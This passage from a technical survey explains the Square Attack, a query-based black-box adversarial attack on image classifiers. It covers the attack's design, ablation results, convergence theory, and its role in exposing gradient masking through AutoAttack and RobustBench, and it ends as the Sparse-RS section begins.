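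The greyscale example is a case of a general result, which Andriushchenko and colleagues state as Proposition 1. If δ is an update drawn in this way, then

‖x̂ + δ − x‖₂ = ε.

Every l2 proposal has exactly the length that the budget allows. Only the two windows change, and the new squared length inside them is the old one plus the unused part of the squared budget, ε² − ‖ν‖². The total therefore rises from ‖ν‖² to ‖ν‖² + (ε² − ‖ν‖²) = ε². The windows may overlap, provided that the attack empties W₂ before it writes to W₁. In the opposite order, it would erase part of the new pattern, and the proposal would fall below the budget.

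The proposition applies to the picture before the final clipping to values between 0 and 1. Suppose an original value of 0.95 would rise by 0.20. Clipping cuts the change to 0.05, which reduces the perturbation's squared length by 0.0400 − 0.0025 = 0.0375. Clipping can only shorten the perturbation, because the original value always lies inside the permitted range. The adversarial picture therefore never exceeds the budget, and the next update can use the lost amount elsewhere. Because clipping leaves some of the budget unused, Andriushchenko and colleagues claim only that the attack uses the budget almost fully.

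torchattacks departs from this procedure. It measures the squared length in the two windows over all three colour channels together, and then gives that full amount to each channel. If the windows hold 2 out of a total of 25, the strengthened window gets 6 and the total rises to 29. The code then scales the whole perturbation back to length ε, which reduces every change outside the windows by about 7%. The length still comes out right before clipping, but the update is no longer purely local.

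### Choosing a loss for targeted attacks

For a targeted attack on a class t, the obvious adaptation of the margin loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, which is negative when t scores highest. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that with this loss, the attack needed more queries than necessary, particularly on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. They suspect that the highest-scoring other class keeps changing between iterations, so the changes to the image tend to cancel out.

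A small example shows how this could happen. The target starts with a score of 3.0 and has two rivals, A and B. The attack using the margin loss accepts two squares in a row:

| | Target | A | B | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.41 |
| After the first square | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.54 |
| After the second square | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.31 |

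The first square lowers A by 0.4 but raises B by 0.9. The margin loss improves anyway, because it depends only on the leader, which is now B at 4.9. The second square lowers B and raises A again. After two accepted squares, A is only 0.2 lower than at the start and B is 0.1 higher. With hundreds of rivals, many more such exchanges are possible.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore use the cross-entropy loss:

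L(f(x̂), t) = −f_t(x̂) + log Σ e^{f_i(x̂)},

where the sum runs over all the classes. This is the negative log-probability of the target class, so lowering the loss means raising the probability of t. Every rival contributes to the sum, whether or not it leads. In the example, the first square raises the cross-entropy from 2.41 to 2.54, because the rise in B outweighs the fall in A, and the attack would reject it.

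Cross-entropy also has a minor drawback, which is that a lower value doesn't always mean the target class t is closer to first place. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for the target, 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B, and a new square changes them to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. The target now leads, so the attack has succeeded, but its lower probability raises the loss, and a strict acceptance rule would reject the picture. torchattacks avoids this by keeping any picture that gets the desired label, whatever its loss. The problem can't arise in an untargeted attack with the margin loss, because a success always brings the loss below every earlier value.

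Andriushchenko and colleagues also started their targeted attacks with smaller squares. They set p to 0.01 for l∞ and 0.02 for l2, so the first l∞ square on Inception-v3's 299-pixel images is 30 pixels wide instead of 67. They raised the query limit to 100,000 for l∞ and 60,000 for l2. The rest of the algorithm matches the untargeted version. But torchattacks uses the margin loss by default for targeted attacks too, so users have to select cross-entropy to get the version that Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend.

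## Why the Square Attack needs few queries

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the l∞ version of the Square Attack with five earlier score-based attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The attacks were untargeted and aimed at three standard networks, Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Each cell below gives the results for the three networks in that order:

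| Attack | Average queries | Failure rate (%) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 197 / 73 / 31 | 0.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 24 / 11 / 1 |
| SignHunter | 471 / 129 / 95 | 1.0 / 0.1 / 0.3 | 95 / 39 / 43 |
| Diagonal CMA, corners only | 424 / 417 / 211 | 2.3 / 1.2 / 0.5 | 20 / 20 / 2 |
| CMA on tiles | 630 / 270 / 219 | 0.8 / 0.0 / 0.1 | 259 / 143 / 107 |
| Parsimonious | 722 / – / – | 1.5 / – / – | 237 / – / – |
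| Bandits | 957 / 727 / 394 | 3.4 / 1.4 / 2.0 | 218 / 136 / 36 |

SignHunter comes closest to the Square Attack on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but still needs 1.8 and 3 times as many queries on average. These averages cover only successful attacks, but that doesn't favor the Square Attack, because it also fails least often. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages on Inception v3 are about 226 for the Square Attack and 566 for SignHunter.

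The median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that at least half of the successful attacks needed only one query. On those images, the striped starting pattern was enough without any squares. The other images needed more queries, which raised the average to 31.

On Inception v3, the diagonal CMA attack has a lower median than the Square Attack, at 20 queries against 24. It is an evolution strategy by Meunier and colleagues that considers only the corners of the l∞ box. But its average is more than twice as high and it fails on 2.3% of images, so it is fast only on easy images.

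### Taking the attack apart

To find out which parts of the design save queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced each part in turn and attacked ResNet-50 again. In some versions, they replaced the square with the same number of pixels scattered at random over the picture. In others, they chose random signs separately for each pixel in the update, rather than using one sign per colour channel. They also tried using rectangles, and starting from uniform random noise instead of stripes.

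| Shape of the update | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | independent | noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | noise | 91 | 26 |
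| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every version fooled the network on all the images, so all the averages cover the same set and a direct comparison is fair.

Gathering the pixels into a square makes the biggest difference, cutting the average number of queries from 401 to 153 even when the signs stay independent. Sharing the signs within the square then cuts it to 73, while sharing them among scattered pixels only cuts it from 401 to 339. A good explanation therefore has to account for why a shared sign helps so much more inside a square.

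Starting with stripes reduces the median query count by a larger proportion than the average. With squares, the stripes lower the average from 91 to 73 and the median from 26 to 11. With scattered pixels, they lower the median from 132 to 48 but leave the average slightly higher. A good start shortens the search on easy images, but the average depends heavily on hard images that need a long search anyway.

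### Why the pixels should form a square

A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network multiplies the values in each s × s window of pixels by its weights w and adds up the results. If an attacker can change every value by up to ε, the output for one window can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. To reach this maximum, the attacker has to change every value that has a non-zero weight by ε, with signs that match the weights.

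Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore ask which shape contains the most complete windows if the attacker may change only k pixels. An a × b rectangle contains (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) of them. Here are the counts for 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter:

| Shape | Complete windows |
|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 4 × 9 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| 3 × 12 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| 2 × 18 | 0 |

Multiplying out the formula explains the pattern:

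(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) = ab − (s − 1)(a + b) + (s − 1)².

The area ab is fixed, so the count is highest when a + b is lowest, which happens when the sides are equal. Proposition 3 in the paper extends this to any shape made of whole pixels, and to values of k that are not square numbers. With a = ⌊√k⌋, b = ⌊k/a⌋ and r = k − ab pixels left over, the highest possible count is

N* = (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) + max(r − s + 1, 0).

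For 40 pixels, the best shape is a 6 × 6 square with the other four pixels in a row along one side. The row adds two windows, for a total of 18.

If an update changes a random 5% of the picture's pixels, scattered across the image, the chance that it covers all nine pixels of a given window is 0.05⁹, or about two in a trillion. The attack on ResNet-50 did need far more queries with scattered pixels than with squares, and somewhat more with rectangles than with squares.

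The proposition gives an intuition for why squares work, but it doesn't predict how many fewer queries they need. It counts the windows where the largest change is possible, and a uniform square often produces a much smaller one. For example, a 3 × 3 filter that detects vertical edges might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The absolute weights add up to 6, so the best pattern would change the output by 6ε. A uniform change adds the same amount on both sides, so the output changes only in windows that straddle the left or right edge of the square. Choosing the sign at each pixel independently would usually change the output a little, but rarely by the maximum, because the signs at all six non-zero weights would have to match those of the weights.

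### Why the pixels should share a sign

The argument for shared signs uses the gradient of the loss, g. Under the linear approximation, a small change δ alters the loss by the inner product ⟨δ, g⟩, the sum of each value's change times its gradient entry. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry had found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so Andriushchenko and colleagues consider an h × h pixel window in which the gradient is constant.

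If all the changes in the window have the same sign, their effects add up, and the total grows as h². If the signs are independent, most of the effects cancel. The typical size of a sum of n random signs is proportional to √n, so the total for h² pixels grows only as h. Setting the gradient and the size of each change to 1 gives these totals for one colour channel:

| Side h | Shared sign | Independent signs, on average |
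|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 8 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 40 |

With a shared sign, steps in the right direction reduce the loss much more. The odds of moving in that direction stay the same, because δ and −δ are equally likely with or without a shared sign, so about half of all small proposals would lower the loss.

This also fits the weak effect of shared signs on scattered pixels. There is little reason to expect gradients at distant pixels to have the same sign, so a shared sign is right for some pixels and wrong for others, and the effects cancel much as they would with independent signs. The argument assumes a constant gradient, but a real gradient varies across a square 50 pixels wide. On ResNet-50, the factor of 60 in the table shrinks to a factor of about two in the number of queries.

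### Proposition 2 and the distribution it leaves out

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search converges under certain conditions. The objective g must be L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. This holds for networks built from smooth functions such as softplus, but not for those that use the common ReLU function, which has a kink at zero. The search must run over the whole space, with no perturbation budget and no clipping. Each update δ_t must average to zero and satisfy two inequalities:

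E‖δ_t‖² ≤ γ_t²C and E|⟨δ_t, v⟩| ≥ C̃γ_t‖v‖ for every direction v.

Here γ_t is the step size, and C and C̃ are positive constants. The inequality on the left limits the length of the updates. The one on the right requires them to have some component along every possible direction, because the search doesn't know where the gradient points. For T steps of size γ_t = γ/√T, Proposition 2 then states that

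min E‖∇g(x_t)‖ ≤ 2/(γC̃√T) · [g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²CL/2],

where the minimum is over the steps of the search. As long as g can't fall forever, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, and four times as many steps halve the bound. The search therefore gets close to a critical point, where the gradient is zero.

The proof follows the expected progress of one step. Smoothness limits how far the objective can stray from its linear approximation:

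g(x + δ) ≤ g(x) + ⟨∇g, δ⟩ + (L/2)‖δ‖².

Random search keeps whichever of the two points has the lower value, so the change in g is at most min(0, ⟨∇g, δ⟩) + (L/2)‖δ‖². Since δ averages to zero, so does ⟨∇g, δ⟩, and its negative part averages exactly −½E|⟨∇g, δ⟩|. The expected decrease in one step is therefore at least

½E|⟨∇g, δ⟩| − (L/2)E‖δ‖².

Applying the two inequalities to this gives ½C̃γ_t‖∇g‖ − ½LCγ_t². The proposition follows by summing over all steps, because the total decrease can't exceed the difference between the starting and final values.

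The expression for a single step shows why a large square works well when its pixels share a sign. The first term is the gain from following the slope, and the second is a penalty for curvature. If the sign is uniform and the gradient is constant across the square, both terms grow as h², so enlarging the square does not change their ratio. With independent signs, the gain grows only as h, while the penalty still grows as h².

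The same reasoning applies to placing several squares at once. If their effects are independent, four squares typically have twice the effect of one but four times the penalty. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) tested multiple squares on ImageNet. On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a single square already gave the lowest failure rate, and extra squares only added queries. On Inception v3, extra squares lowered the failure rate slightly at best, raised it when there were too many, and increased the average number of queries.

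Proposition 2 does not cover the best-performing l∞ attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a direction v whose signs alternate from pixel to pixel. In a simple version, v is +1 in every odd column and −1 in every even column. A uniform square with an even side covers equally many columns of each kind, so ⟨δ, v⟩ = 0 whatever its position and sign, and no positive C̃ can satisfy the condition. If the gradient had this pattern, a square with an even side would have no first-order effect on the loss, and the search could stall far from a critical point. For an image 224 pixels wide, the schedule includes even sides of 50, 18, 6 and 4.

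Squares with independent signs satisfy the condition. Each pixel has its own random sign, so a pattern in the gradient can't systematically cancel them out. The Khintchine inequality shows that a sum of numbers with random signs has an average absolute value of at least 1/√2 times the numbers' Euclidean length. The version with a guarantee needs 153 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 73 for the version without one, because the guarantee must hold for every possible gradient, including alternating stripes. The faster version relies on neighbouring gradients being similar.

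Even for independent signs, the proposition describes a simpler search than the real one, which clips its changes and works within a budget. It also doesn't establish whether a critical point is an adversarial example. It gives some reason to think random search is a sound method, but the explanation for the low query counts has to come from the structure of images and networks.

### The proposal or the acceptance rule?

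In the ablation, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied how the search samples changes, but not how it decides which to keep. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) keeps the random squares and replaces the rest of the search.

Consensus-based optimisation keeps a population of candidate pictures. In each round, it computes an average of the population, weighting a candidate with loss f in proportion to e^(−αf), so better candidates count for more, especially when α is large. Every candidate then moves towards the average and receives some random noise. The method has no acceptance test, so a candidate keeps its noise even if the noise makes it worse.

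Roith and colleagues first used Gaussian noise on a low-resolution perturbation, which they enlarged to the size of the photograph. In a later version, each candidate received random squares instead, drawn and shrunk according to the Square Attack's own procedure. For comparison, they also quote results for the Cauchy (1+1) strategy of Meunier and colleagues, which has the same acceptance rule as the Square Attack but draws large random changes to a grid of tiles. Together these give both search methods with and without squares:

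| Search method | Proposed changes | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | squares | 197 | 73 | 31 |
| Consensus-based | squares | 227 | 96 | 40 |
| Random search | Cauchy noise on tiles | 510 | 218 | 67 |
| Consensus-based | low-resolution Gaussian noise | 417 | 250 | 140 |

The numbers are average queries over successful attacks. Switching to squares cuts them by roughly half or more under either method. With squares, replacing random search with the other method increases queries by 15% to 32%. Without squares, neither method is consistently better. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from the square proposals.

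The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The versions with squares also start from stripes, although the ablation suggests that this matters little, since random search with squares still needed only 91 queries on ResNet-50 when it started from random noise. Roith and colleagues also copied the figures for both random searches from the original papers, and such figures can differ from the results of a rerun by more than the gap between 197 and 227. When they reran SimBA-DCT on Inception v3 with its published code, it succeeded on 86.9% of images and needed 2,112 queries on average, compared with 97.8% and 1,283 in the original paper. They suspect a difference in set-up, such as the choice of images.

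In another experiment by Roith and colleagues, squares did worse than low-resolution noise. They described each perturbation by the positions and sizes of 50 squares, fixed the colours at the start, and let the optimiser adjust all these numbers together. On Inception v3, consensus-based optimisation failed on 20.9% of images with squares and 1.5% with low-resolution noise, while NES failed on 29.6% and 1.6%. One move in this version can shift every square, whereas a move in the Square Attack changes only one area. This restriction appears to matter as much as the square shape.

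(The NES runs also isolate the effect of the stripes. On VGG-16, NES had a median of 154 queries with low-resolution noise and a median of 1 when it began from stripes, even though it then failed on 14.9% of the images.)

The search still needs some way of favouring good changes. In a test on 50 images, Roith and colleagues removed the pull towards the average, so each candidate collected random squares. This version needed more queries than the versions with the pull.

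Averaging can also weaken the attack. If one candidate has changed a value by +0.05 and another by −0.05, an equally weighted average leaves the value unchanged, so the budget at that point goes unused. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the change is +0.04. Roith and colleagues found that a larger α gave stronger attacks, because it moves the average closer to the best candidate. When the average reaches that candidate, the method behaves rather like random search, which keeps the best picture and never averages.

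### Averages that cover different images

The l2 results look less favourable at first. On Inception v3, with ε = 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the Square Attack needed 1,100 queries on average and SimBA-DCT only 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images, and the Square Attack on 7.1%. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recalculated the averages for the images on which Bandits, SimBA and the Square Attack all succeed:

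| Attack | Failure rate | Average over own successes | Average with failures counted as 10,000 | Average on shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 2,320 | 536 |
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 3,970 | 647 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 1,732 | 352 |

SimBA's average hardly changes because the shared images make up most of its successes, but the Square Attack's average falls by two thirds. If the shared set contains nearly all of SimBA's successes, the Square Attack needed about 2,800 queries for each of the other images it fooled. Those images raised its average, while SimBA's average of 651 excludes its failures on them.

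SimBA also has little chance of succeeding after roughly a thousand queries, because its accepted steps have used up the l2 budget by then. Its average query count over successful attacks therefore stays low, no matter how many images it fails on.

The correction also matters on ResNet-50. When each attack is measured on its own successes, SimBA needs 582 queries and the Square Attack 616, but on the shared images they need 563 and 287. The Square Attack's advantage in l2 is real, since on the shared images it needs at least 1.5 times fewer queries on average than either rival across all three networks.

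Roith and colleagues give a more extreme example, from attacks that may change only one pixel. With a limit of 10,000 queries on Inception v3, the Cauchy (1+1) strategy succeeded on 4.3% of images and averaged 32 queries over its successes. Consensus-based optimisation succeeded on 7.5% and averaged 1,131. With failures included, the averages are 9,571 for the Cauchy strategy and 9,325 for consensus-based optimisation, so the latter now has the lower average. Roith and colleagues recommend including failures in the average when success rates differ a lot.

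### Targeted attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues got mixed results when they used the Square Attack to make Inception v3 produce one particular wrong label. In l∞, the attack succeeded on every image and used fewer queries than competing attacks. In l2, it failed on 33.5% of the images within 60,000 queries, a higher failure rate than Bandits' or SimBA's. If each failure counted as 60,000 queries, the failures would add about 20,000 queries to the average over all images.

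Other methods that do well on untargeted attacks also lose their advantage on targeted ones. Roith and colleagues tested attacks on Inception v3 with low-resolution noise and an l∞ budget of 0.05. In the untargeted setting, consensus-based optimisation needed 417 queries and NES needed 1,388. In the targeted setting, with a limit of 100,000 queries, consensus-based optimisation needed more queries than NES (14,478 against 10,164) and failed about twice as often. The Cauchy (1+1) strategy also did poorly on targeted attacks, although it accepts changes by the same rule as the Square Attack.

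Roith and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy two-input classifier. In their targeted example, the successful points occupy a tiny region at the edge of the permitted area, and averaging the candidates pulls them inwards, away from that region. The Square Attack avoids this problem because it doesn't average, and its l∞ proposals stay at or near the corners of the permitted box. But the l2 version also keeps its perturbation close to the full permitted length and still misses the target on a third of the images, so staying at the edge can't be enough alone.

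## Exposing false claims of robustness

A defence can appear robust only because its developers tested it with a weak attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, which misleads attacks that use gradients but leaves adversarial examples in place. The Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it provides a separate check on such defences.

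### Staircases, plateaus and noise

A staircase-shaped loss shows how gradient masking works. Suppose an attacker can adjust a single value x. The margin loss is 0.5 while x is between 0 and 0.1, 0.4 between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, turning negative once x passes 0.6. The slope is zero on every step, so a gradient attack that starts at x = 0.05 has no direction to follow. Finite differences fail too, because the loss is still 0.5 when x moves by 0.0001 either way.

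Random search only has to compare two scores. If it proposes moves of up to 0.2, it may try x = 0.17, get a loss of 0.4 and keep the change. A few more moves like this take it to the bottom. The l∞ version of the Square Attack makes especially large moves, of up to 2ε per value.

Random search also gets stuck if a plateau is wider than its moves. If each step of the staircase were 0.5 wide, every proposal from x = 0.05 would leave the loss unchanged. The Square Attack rejects ties, so it wouldn't drift towards the edge.

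Noisy scores cause a different problem. Suppose the current picture has a true loss of 0.30, but a random error makes the query return 0.22. The attack records 0.22 as the score to beat, and will then usually reject a square that truly lowers the loss to 0.26. Averaging 20 queries per proposal makes the typical error about 4.5 times smaller, but costs 20 times as many queries. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried this on a randomised defence that classified 82.4% of images correctly without an attack. The Square Attack only reduced this to 78.6%, while a gradient attack that averaged 20 gradients per step reduced it to 48.8%. (Noise may not be the only reason, since they also cut the Square Attack to 1,000 iterations to save time.)

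The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls gradients like those of the staircase "shattered". The other two kinds of obfuscated gradients it lists are random gradients and gradients that vanish or explode.

A gradient can vanish because of rounding alone. If the correct class has a logit 110 higher than every other class, the other classes each have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero too. Dividing all the logits by 10 restores the gradient without changing any labels. Croce and Hein found this problem in a real CIFAR-10 defence, where a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the Square Attack lowered it to 48.0%. The Square Attack's margin loss compares the logits directly, so a drop from 110 to 108 still changes it. If the model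 returned only rounded probabilities, the search would also face a plateau.

### Defences that gradient attacks overrated

Madry and colleagues trained a well-known network on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, to resist l∞ changes of up to 0.3. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it in l2 instead. At ε = 2.5, its robust accuracy was 69.2% under one run of the gradient attack PGD, 51.3% under ten runs from different random starting points, and 36.0% under 100 runs. Under a single run of the Square Attack with 10,000 queries, it was 2.4%. Extra PGD restarts kept finding more adversarial examples, which was already a sign of a problem.

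Other black-box attacks did much worse on the same network. Bandits left its accuracy at 32.4%, SimBA at 75.8% and SignHunter at 94.9%. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, so an l2 budget of 2.5 limits each change to 2.5/√784, or about 0.09. The network had been trained to withstand changes more than three times as large. An attack that avoids gradients therefore still has to search the right part of the permitted region.

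The largest gaps between robust accuracy under PGD and under the Square Attack came from post-averaging, a defence that samples random points on spheres around the input and averages the network's outputs. With an l∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.4% under PGD and 15.8% under the Square Attack. On ImageNet, it was 76.1% under PGD, barely below the 77.3% without an attack, and 0.4% under the Square Attack. The defence is random, but averaging presumably keeps the noise in its scores low enough for random search to work.

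Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a pair of defences that Andriushchenko and Hein had helped to break in 2018. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to different images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. This table gives the robust accuracy that each attack left, with an l∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
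|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

With 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, PGD beats the Square Attack in three of the four rows. The Square Attack ran only once, with a limit of 20,000 queries. Its main advantage here is that a developer could have used it to find the weakness with little computation.

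On networks that really are robust, the Square Attack roughly matches the best gradient attacks. Against Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, with the l∞ budget used in its training, the Square Attack left 88.25% robust accuracy and the best white-box attack left 88.13%. On a network trained with TRADES, another standard defence, the Square Attack did slightly better, leaving 92.58% against the best white-box attack's 93.33%. The gaps are 12 and 75 images out of 10,000 test digits. The Square Attack was not query-efficient in these tests, since it used up to a million queries per digit (50 runs of 20,000).

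### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined the Square Attack with three gradient attacks to form AutoAttack, a test that runs without any tuning. They wanted it to be the minimum test for a new defence, and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It consists of:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them at fixed checkpoints if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
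2. **APGD with the DLR loss.** This aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB.** This looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine target classes.
4. **The Square Attack.** This gets one run of 5,000 queries.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss prevents the rounding problem described above. For a correct class y, its untargeted form is

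DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is the same.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers on all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Here are six of the models, labelled by the method behind each defence:

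| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data, CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Training on diverse attacks, MNIST | 98.47% | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
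| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Ensemble diversity, CIFAR-10 | 93.44% | 0.18% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 88.55% | 0.00% |

The Square Attack was the strongest single attack on only 9 of the 49 models, eight of them trained on MNIST. On those eight, the ensemble's result was about 0.8 to 5.6 points lower than the best gradient attack's. The Square Attack rarely made much difference on CIFAR-10. For 20 of the 25 models tested with an l∞ budget of 8/255, the ensemble's result was within half a point of the best gradient attack's, so the Square Attack can't have contributed more than that. It contributed nothing on the six l2 models.

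The exception on CIFAR-10 was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which activations are kept, so the output jumps, similar to the staircase. The original paper had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. The gradient attacks had already disproved this, but the Square Attack lowered the figure much further.

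### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) is a public leaderboard of defences, built around AutoAttack. AutoAttack's four attacks are run in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, in case someone finds a stronger attack.

The leaderboard also uses the Square Attack to flag models whose robustness may be overestimated. AutoAttack prints a warning if the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. In the 2021 version of the paper, only one of the leaderboard's 101 entries for l∞ and l2 attacks, the k-winners-take-all model, carried the warning. When Croce and colleagues ran the Square Attack on it with 30 restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack had therefore also overestimated the model's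 robustness, though by far less than the original paper had.

One warning in 101 entries probably understates how useful the Square Attack is, because RobustBench leaves out many of the models where it would matter most. RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, and it excludes defences with zero gradients, random outputs, or an optimisation loop that runs during each prediction. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard test is reliable for these defences. They consider gradient-free attacks generally weaker than gradient attacks, so the former can't simply replace the latter when the gradient is zero.

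AutoAttack was still the usual test in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's current standard tool. Researchers also use it outside work on defences, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 images per model in a study of privacy. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for listing only robust models. Without ordinary models for comparison, readers can't see how much normal accuracy a defence gives up.

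*Auto-ART* (2026) describes the state of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. It also cites work on purification, a defence that uses an image generator to clean the input before classification. Some tests overstated the robustness of purification because they ran the random cleaning step only once or computed the gradients incorrectly. RobustBench's rules largely exclude defences of this kind, so a good AutoAttack score means less for them than for an ordinary network.

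### What a win or a failure proves

When the Square Attack beats a gradient attack, it produces misclassified images that anyone can check by running the model on them, so the gradient attack's robust accuracy must have been too high. This doesn't prove that the model masks its gradients, because the gradient attack may only have needed better settings or more restarts. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls black-box success combined with white-box failure a "strong indication" of obfuscated gradients, which I think is about right. In AutoAttack's test of the Madry MNIST network in l∞, the best gradient attack left 90.57% robust accuracy and the Square Attack 88.56%, but white-box attacks that used more computation had already reached 88.13%. Masking becomes the more likely explanation when a well-tuned gradient attack loses by a wide margin, or when a repair such as rescaling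 the logits makes the gradient attack work.

A failed Square Attack is much weaker evidence about a model's robustness than a successful one. In the table above, the Square Attack left the ensemble-diversity model with 88.55% robust accuracy, while a gradient attack left it with 0.01%. Developers who had run only the Square Attack would have wrongly concluded that the defence was excellent.

Defences can also resist both kinds of attack without being robust. Athalye and colleagues listed five common signs of obfuscated gradients, one of which is that black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, although the original paper had warned that the list might be incomplete. Their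 counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs.

They trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. Under PGD with ε = 4/255, one version of the defence appeared to raise robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, the figure dropped to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. The defence had appeared to help because the noisy gradient made the attack less effective.

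Recent papers still cite passed tests as evidence of robustness. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results to guard against gradient masking, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses such results as part of its case that a new defence doesn't rely on masking. This is reasonable evidence, since AutoAttack has exposed many weak defences, but a stronger attack could still lower the reported robustness.

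Proving robustness requires a lower bound on robust accuracy, which some training methods make it possible to compute. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's test was proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, mostly because of the Square Attack. The true value therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Such tight bounds are unusual, and Croce and colleagues note that guarantees are often far below a model's actual robustness, especially if the model wasn't trained to have them.

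## Sparse changes, learned proposals and vision transformers (2020-2026)

The l∞ Square Attack changes nearly every pixel by a small amount. From 2020, researchers also used random search to change a few pixels completely, and tried to improve how the search picks its next change. Some tested their attacks on vision transformers, which, unlike convolutional networks, don't slide small filters across a picture.

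### Sparse-RS: searching for positions and colours

A sparse attack may change at most k pixels (an l0 limit), with no limit on how much each one changes. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) adapted random search to this setting. With k = 50, the attack may change 0.1% of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph.

The attack has to find both the right pixels and the right colours:

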